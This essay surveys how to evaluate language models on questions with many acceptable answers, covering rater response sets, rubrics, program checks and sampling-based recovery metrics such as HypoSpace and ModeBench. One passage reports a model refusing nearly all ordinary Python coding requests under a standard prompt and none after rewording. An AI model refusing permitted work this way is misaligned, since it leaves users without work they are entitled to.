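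An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices lose information even if raters never make mistakes. For example, in one group of raters, 60% think that only "yes" is reasonable and 40% think that only "no" is. In another group, everyone finds both answers reasonable, but 60% pick "yes" when forced to choose. The two groups' forced choices are identical, but if a judge answers "no", 60% of the first group would find that answer unreasonable and nobody in the second group would.

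*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from three collections of emotion labels. Very different sets of annotations can produce the same vote shares, so the paper recommends keeping each annotator's labels.

A task avoids the loss if it has an option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to pick it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on such a task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without the extra option. Forcing raters to pick one answer also distorted the choice of judge more than their careless mistakes did.

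They then tested five LLM judges on real comments from a dataset called Civil Comments. The dataset has only forced choices, and one of its options covers both "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume how many raters who picked that option would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the selected judge made the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment, under three ways of selecting it:

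| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Most agreement with the majority | Most answers in the acceptable set | Closest to the acceptance rates | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The third column shows any-one scoring, which counts a judge's answer as right if it is in the set that raters find acceptable. Choosing a judge this way never gave a worse one than majority agreement did, and at 40% it gave a far better one. The fourth column compares the judge's own response sets with the raters' sets, and this method did very badly when few raters would have accepted both answers. Response sets therefore don't guarantee a good choice of judge, and the size of the benefit depends on a share that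 the researchers assumed.

### Where the alternatives come from

Most datasets have no response sets, so researchers have to build alternatives from the labels that different people gave. The simplest is the union of those labels, but a single careless label is enough to make a wrong answer acceptable. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), which lets annotators give several emotions, uses the union of their labels as one of its targets.

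*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) suggests how often this would happen. The task is to name the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. The researchers examined a sample of 100 items and attributed 31% of the annotations to real ambiguity in the text and 11% to annotation errors. Taking the union would therefore let in about one error for every three real alternatives. Guerdan and colleagues instead set a minimum share of raters who must accept an answer. As with input groups, this minimum also removes some rare but correct answers.

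Disagreement between raters is weaker evidence than it seems that an item has several acceptable answers. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people relabelled the emotions in lines of dialogue and often disagreed. The paper concludes that many lines have several plausible readings. That is likely, but each person could give only one label per line, so the data don't show whether they would have accepted each other's choices.

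Averaging can be worse than picking one alternative. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, one examiner gave marks between 1 and 2 and the other two gave marks between 6 and 8. The average would be between 4.3 and 6, a mark that probably none of them would defend. A scorer could instead accept either range, but an LLM judge that switched between the two from essay to essay would then also get a perfect score.

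Ignoring alternatives also limits the score a good system can reach. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tests methods that turn written survey responses into ratings on a scale. Its first author considered about 14 of the 69 expected ratings arguable, usually because the next point on the scale would also be reasonable. A perfect method that picked the recorded rating in half of those cases would have an exact match of 90%. The study puts the limit at 87–90%, and its LLM baseline already scores 87%. Accepting both ratings in the arguable cases would remove this limit, but one author's judgement is weak evidence of which cases are arguable.

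Some benchmark designers remove such questions instead. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, has a language model solve each multiple-choice item and reject it if more than one option is correct. This is sensible when the item is meant to have one answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* explains that an item can lack a single answer because its instructions give too little context or its concepts are not clearly defined. "Name a US state that borders Mexico" has neither problem but still has four correct answers. A benchmark without any such questions would leave out a large part of what people ask.

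### Rubrics and program checks

For many requests, such as writing a sorting program, nobody can list all the acceptable answers. Recall then has no meaning, and a scorer who used a gold list would reject nearly every good reply. The scorer can instead run the program on test cases and accept it if it passes, even if nobody thought of that solution beforehand.

Unlike a gold list, which tends to reject correct answers, a weak check tends to accept wrong ones. For example, a sorting program that deletes duplicates will pass if none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A system can also pass a check by luck. There are 21 primes between 100 and 200, so a system that answers "Name a prime between 100 and 200" with a random whole number from that range is right about 21% of the time. Scores on any-one questions are easier to interpret when the score for guessing is shown with them.

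When no program can check the reply, researchers often use a rubric, a list of statements that a good reply should satisfy. Each statement is a required part, and any wording or example that satisfies it is an alternative. The share of statements satisfied is recall by parts. Unless the rubric also deducts points for errors, the score doesn't measure precision, and a reply could satisfy every statement, add several false claims and still get full marks.

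The scorer still has to decide whether each statement is satisfied. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of three LLM judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Gemini was the strictest. Cohen's kappa between judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. If two judges each accepted 70% of the statements, a kappa of 0.58 would mean they disagreed on about 18% of them, and a kappa of 0.77 would mean they disagreed on about 10%. A majority vote reduces the effect of one unusually strict judge, but it can't correct a mistake that two judges share.

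### The stock answer

Any-one scoring can't distinguish a model that can give every acceptable answer from one that can give only one. When asked for a US state bordering Mexico, a model that can name only Texas gets full marks, as does one that can name all four. That is fair for the person who asked, because both replies are equally useful, but it hides a difference that matters to a researcher measuring how many of the answers each model can give.

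The researcher can ask for the full list and use ordinary recall, but the score then also depends on when the model stops listing. A follow-up question such as "Name another US state that borders Mexico, apart from Texas" avoids this. The question should exclude whichever state the model gave first, since a model that always answers California would pass a test that always excluded Texas. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and repeating the question with every state already named excluded, until the model fails, shows how many of the four states it can produce.

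A stock answer can also cause trouble when many people ask the same question. If an assistant recommends the same beach to a thousand tourists who ask for a quiet one near Lisbon, the beach will soon be crowded. A scorer that looks at each reply alone may still accept them all and give the assistant an average score of 100%.

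## Measuring how much of the acceptable set repeated samples cover

Another way to test whether a model can give more than a stock answer is to ask it the same question many times, merge duplicate answers and compare this proposed set with the full set of acceptable answers. The proposed set depends on the number of replies drawn, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

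### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, test models on observations that several hypotheses explain equally well. They chose three kinds of problem that are small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis:

- *Causal graphs*: the model sees which items change when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes arrows from causes to effects. If disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C, the chain A → B → C fits. So does the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C.
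- *Block structures*: the model sees a grid from above and proposes a structure up to three blocks high, with no floating blocks. Each occupied square can hold one, two or three blocks, so three occupied squares allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures.
- *Genetic interactions*: the model sees how two yes-or-no traits of the parents affect a trait of the offspring, and proposes a logical formula such as "x and not y".

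For N samples on a problem with g valid hypotheses, the three scores are

validity = valid samples / N

uniqueness = distinct samples / N

recovery = distinct valid samples / g

Validity is precision calculated without removing repeated answers, and recovery is the recall of the merged set. Uniqueness counts every answer that differs from the earlier ones, even if the answer is wrong. It has no equivalent among the set scores, because a set has no repeats.

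F1 on the merged set hides repetition, as four sets of samples for a question with ten valid answers show:

| Samples | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery | F1 after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 draws: five different valid answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 draws: the same five, 20 times each | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 draws: one valid answer 95 times, five different wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
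| 100 draws: one wrong answer 95 times, five different valid ones | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The first two rows have the same F1, although the second took 20 times as many draws. In the last two rows, merging gives a wrong answer the same weight whether the system gave it once or 95 times. The system in the last row is wrong 95% of the time, yet its F1 is five times that of a system that is right 95% of the time. It is more useful than that system only if the answers are easy to check.

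### Expected recovery

Let sᵢ be the chance that one draw produces valid answer i. As with success within k tries, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in N independent draws is 1 − (1 − sᵢ)ᴺ. Averaging over the g valid answers gives

expected recovery = (1/g) × sum over i of [1 − (1 − sᵢ)ᴺ]

Suppose a question has ten valid answers, and a model gives one of them with probability 0.91 and each of the other nine with probability 0.01, so every sample is valid. After ten draws, the common answer has almost certainly appeared, but each rare answer has only a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of having appeared. On average, the ten draws recover (1 + 9 × 0.096)/10, or about 19%, of the valid answers.

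The table compares this model with three others:

| Chance of each answer | Validity | Recovery, 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 91%, nine at 1% | 100% | 10% | 19% | 67% |
| Two at 50%, the others never | 100% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| All ten at 5%, otherwise wrong | 50% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| All ten at 10% | 100% | 10% | 65% | 100% |

The first two models cover almost the same share of the acceptable set after ten draws, but only the first gains from further draws. The third is wrong half the time and still covers more than either. A recovery score therefore means little without the number of draws, and it is better to report scores for several different numbers of draws.

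The last model reaches 65% after ten draws. No model can do better on average with independent draws, because expected recovery is highest when all the answers are equally likely. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) tests generators on the 365,596 ways to place 14 queens on a 14 × 14 chessboard so that none attacks another. After 500,000 draws, one version had produced 44.8% of them. It is fairer to compare this with 75% than with 100%, because error-free, perfectly even sampling would produce only about 75% in the same number of draws.

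d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use the same sum to count distinct correct answers. They also propose a score that does not reward a model merely for being right more often, which is the chance that two correct replies differ:

diversity = 1 − (sum over i of qᵢ²)

Here qᵢ is the share of correct replies that give answer i. The first model in the table scores 0.17, the second 0.50 and the last two 0.90. This score is also an incomplete measure of coverage, since the second model scores higher than the first even though it can never produce eight of the ten answers.

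### What HypoSpace found

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, usually drawing as many samples as there were valid hypotheses. The table shows validity followed by recovery for the block structures as the number of occupied squares rises from one to three:

| Model | 3 valid structures | 9 valid structures | 27 valid structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
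| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% / 96% | 99% / 99% | 99% / 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 78% | 62% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 63% / 59% | 39% / 31% | 19% / 14% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that validity often stays high while recovery falls as the valid set grows. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, but GPT-5 loses almost no recovery, and the other two models lose both validity and recovery.

Because N equals g here, the gap between validity and recovery is the share of samples that repeat a valid answer. On the hardest causal graphs, GPT-4o had a validity of 73% and a recovery of 7%, so about two thirds of its samples were repeats. On the hardest genetic problems, GPT-5 had a validity of 65% and a recovery of 48%, so invalid samples lowered its recovery by 35 points and repeats by only 17.

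GPT-5's 99% recovery on the block structures can't come from independent draws, because 27 independent draws from 27 equally likely answers would recover 64% of them on average. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as independent, but their procedure also gives the model its earlier proposals. Their recovery scores therefore measure how well a model can continue a list without repeating itself, as it would if a user kept asking for another answer. They don't show how varied the replies to separate users would be.

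Repeated samples also miss some kinds of hypothesis more than others. On the hardest causal graphs, Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the valid graphs with at most three arrows but only 36% of the larger ones. Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to correct such a bias. Stratified sampling instead divides the possible answers into groups, such as small and large graphs, and draws from each group separately. In the example with one answer at 91%, splitting ten draws evenly between that answer and the group of nine rare ones would raise expected recovery from 19% to 50%. Chen and colleagues found that stratified decoding partly mitigates the collapse, and they consider it more promising than drawing more samples. However, it requires a useful way to divide the answers in advance.

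### Results for models from 2026

d'Aliberti and colleagues ran a similar test, ModeBench, on seven leading models available by September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its five kinds of task range from colouring a graph to writing Python code, and a program checks each reply and identifies which solution it gives. In some tasks, different solutions are different routes to the same result.

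Each model answered each problem eight times, without seeing its earlier replies. Excluding the Python tasks, more than 99% of the problems at the hardest of three levels were solved at least once by every model. But the eight replies contained on average only 1.35 different solutions for Claude Opus 5, the lowest of the seven models, and 1.79 for Kimi K3, the highest.

Hundreds of samples can still miss most of the correct answers, because a model's correct replies may be concentrated on a few of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. Depending on the difficulty level, the model found an average of 1.7 to 2.6 graph colourings per problem, and 4.9 to 6.9 solutions to a planning task with about 16 or 17 known ones. On the hardest Python problems, it found an average of 1.3 solutions out of about 355.

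*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared models with people on 100 puzzles that have three to eight solutions each. It measured normalized entropy, which is 0 if every correct answer is the same and 1 if the correct answers are spread evenly across the solutions. The average was 0.82 for people, 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.02 on the Sudoku puzzles. However, the human answers came from many people, and one person who solved the same puzzle a hundred times might repeat one answer as often as a model does. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of replacing many people with one model than about whether one person's answers vary more than a model's.

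### The prompt and the temperature

A model may leave out an answer because it can't produce it or because it nearly always produces another one first. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) separates these two causes using puzzles with two, four or six solutions, ranked in the order a simple search would find them. In the three main models tested, the last-ranked solution to the six-solution puzzles made up only 4–10% of replies. When added facts ruled out every other solution, the models gave the remaining one 95–100% of the time on average. The added facts also make the puzzle easier, so this result shows that the models can reach the rare solutions with help, but not that they considered them in the original puzzle.

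Hou and Tang found that the models often behaved as if they filled in the most restricted item first, tried values in the order listed and reported the first solution that worked. This suggests that changing the order could produce more varied solutions. Randomly relabelling the values and shuffling the facts before each request raised the effective share of solutions in use by 28–39 percentage points. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, the increase was equivalent to using 4.6 of six solutions instead of 2.5, while validity fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Telling the models to choose a solution at random changed the share by no more than two points, and raising the temperature by 0.25 added two to nine points.

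Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter even more. On ModeBench's middle level, Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 Python requests under the standard prompt and none under a reworded one. Its accuracy rose from 0.3% to 100%. The same rewording cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 59% to 17%. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the answers.

Splitting the samples between two models also increases coverage slightly. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight replies from one model with four from each of two models. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixture contained more distinct solutions than the average of the two models alone, but only by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions.

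Developers sometimes draw a large pool of replies and then select a few. The pool sets an upper limit on recall, because the selection can't include an answer that the pool lacks. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports results for both stages on 100 ambiguous database questions, each with two or three valid interpretations. The four selection methods kept 51–53% of the interpretations in their pools. Reporting pool coverage separately lets developers see whether to improve the sampling or the selection.

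### Which answers count as the same

Recovery also depends on which answers count as the same. HypoSpace merges formulas that differ only in order, grouping or direct repetition, so "x and y" matches "y and x". But it treats "x" and "x or (x and y)" as different hypotheses, although they give the same output for every input.

Counting formulas separately when they compute the same function can inflate the valid set considerably. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. One of the genetic problems has a single observation, which fixes the output for one combination and leaves 2³ = 8 functions, but its gold set has 40 formulas. GPT-4o found nine of them (22.5% recovery) and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 (57.5%). If the scorer merged equivalent formulas, either model could turn out to have found all eight functions.

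Treating the formulas as separate answers makes sense if they represent different biological mechanisms, as Chen and colleagues intend. But further observations of the two traits could not distinguish between formulas for the same function. On the hardest genetic problems, none of the seven models recovered any formula with four or five operators, which is a serious failure only if the longer formulas add something the shorter ones don't.

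The rule for counting solutions as distinct can also change conclusions about training. d'Aliberti and colleagues developed a training method in which a model rehearses every distinct solution it has found. On the middle level's Python tasks, the method produced 0.43 more solutions per eight replies than ordinary training. Many of those solutions were pairs of divisors, such as 3 and 4 for the number 12. When the researchers counted each pair as one solution, the gain fell to 0.08. This is a reason to decide which differences matter to users before looking at the results.

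### When no complete list exists

Recovery, like recall, is undefined when nobody can list all the good answers, as with riddles or names for a horse. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count the distinct replies instead. They use 1,100 prompts, 100 of their own and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two replies count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

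The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new reply with one random member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. If no group matches, the reply starts a new one. The main score is the number of groups in ten replies.

On the other 100 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Errors of that size narrow the range of scores. If the classifier got 20% of both kinds of pair wrong, independently, ten identical replies would form about 2.0 groups on average and ten different replies about 5.5. The published averages run from 1.8 to 6.7, so the classifier must have made errors somewhat less often than that on the replies it grouped. Small differences between models are still unreliable.

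A count of groups also rewards nonsense, as long as each reply is different nonsense. The second score, utility, therefore multiplies each new reply by a quality rating u from 1 to 10, and gives repeats nothing. It assumes that after each reply the user asks for another with probability f, which is set at 0.8:

utility = (1 − f)/(1 − fᵏ) × (sum over new replies i of fⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ)

With k = 10, ten different replies rated 8 have a utility of 8, while ten copies of one such reply have a utility of 1.8.

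| Model | Distinct replies in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

These models are old, so the table is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows why both scores are necessary, because Llama 3.2 1B has the most distinct replies but a lower utility than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

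Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Three models gave less varied answers than the researchers when asked separately each time, but about as varied when shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one. As in HypoSpace, models can produce many more answers than appear in independent samples.

Evidence about open-ended replies is more disputed than evidence from puzzles. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticise another study for comparing replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts. Replies to the same prompt will resemble each other simply because they share a topic. NoveltyBench avoids this problem by measuring whether a second reply would be useful, but its results depend on the classifier it uses.

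### When coverage is worth wanting

Coverage matters when missing an answer has consequences. A scientist needs rival hypotheses to design an experiment that can distinguish between them. Someone searching software for security flaws wants to find all of them, because an attacker needs only one. A doctor listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis) wants to include any dangerous one until it is ruled out.

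Recovery gives every answer equal weight, which suits few of these cases. Missing a heart attack, for example, is much worse than missing a strained muscle. A scorer can instead weight each answer by importance and divide the total weight of the answers found by the total weight of the gold set. For flaws and diagnoses, the gold set is usually incomplete, so the score measures coverage of the known answers only.

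Alternatives are also useful as backups. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct replies to a problem, removed an option, such as one of the colours in a graph-colouring problem, and checked whether any reply still worked. Rehearsing distinct solutions in training raised the share of cases with a working reply by up to 20 percentage points for graph colouring, but by only 0.1 points for algebra. They also warn that more solutions aren't always better, since one that passes the checks may still be risky or costly.

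For many requests, variety is useless or harmful. Every customer who asks about a refund policy should get the same answer. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about medical and legal uses, and leave open whether a model should recommend the same car every time. Increasing variety can also reduce accuracy. On logic puzzles written in ordinary language, Hou and Tang found that the higher temperature lowered one model's validity by 8.7 percentage points. A user who reads only one reply would get more wrong answers without seeing the extra variety.
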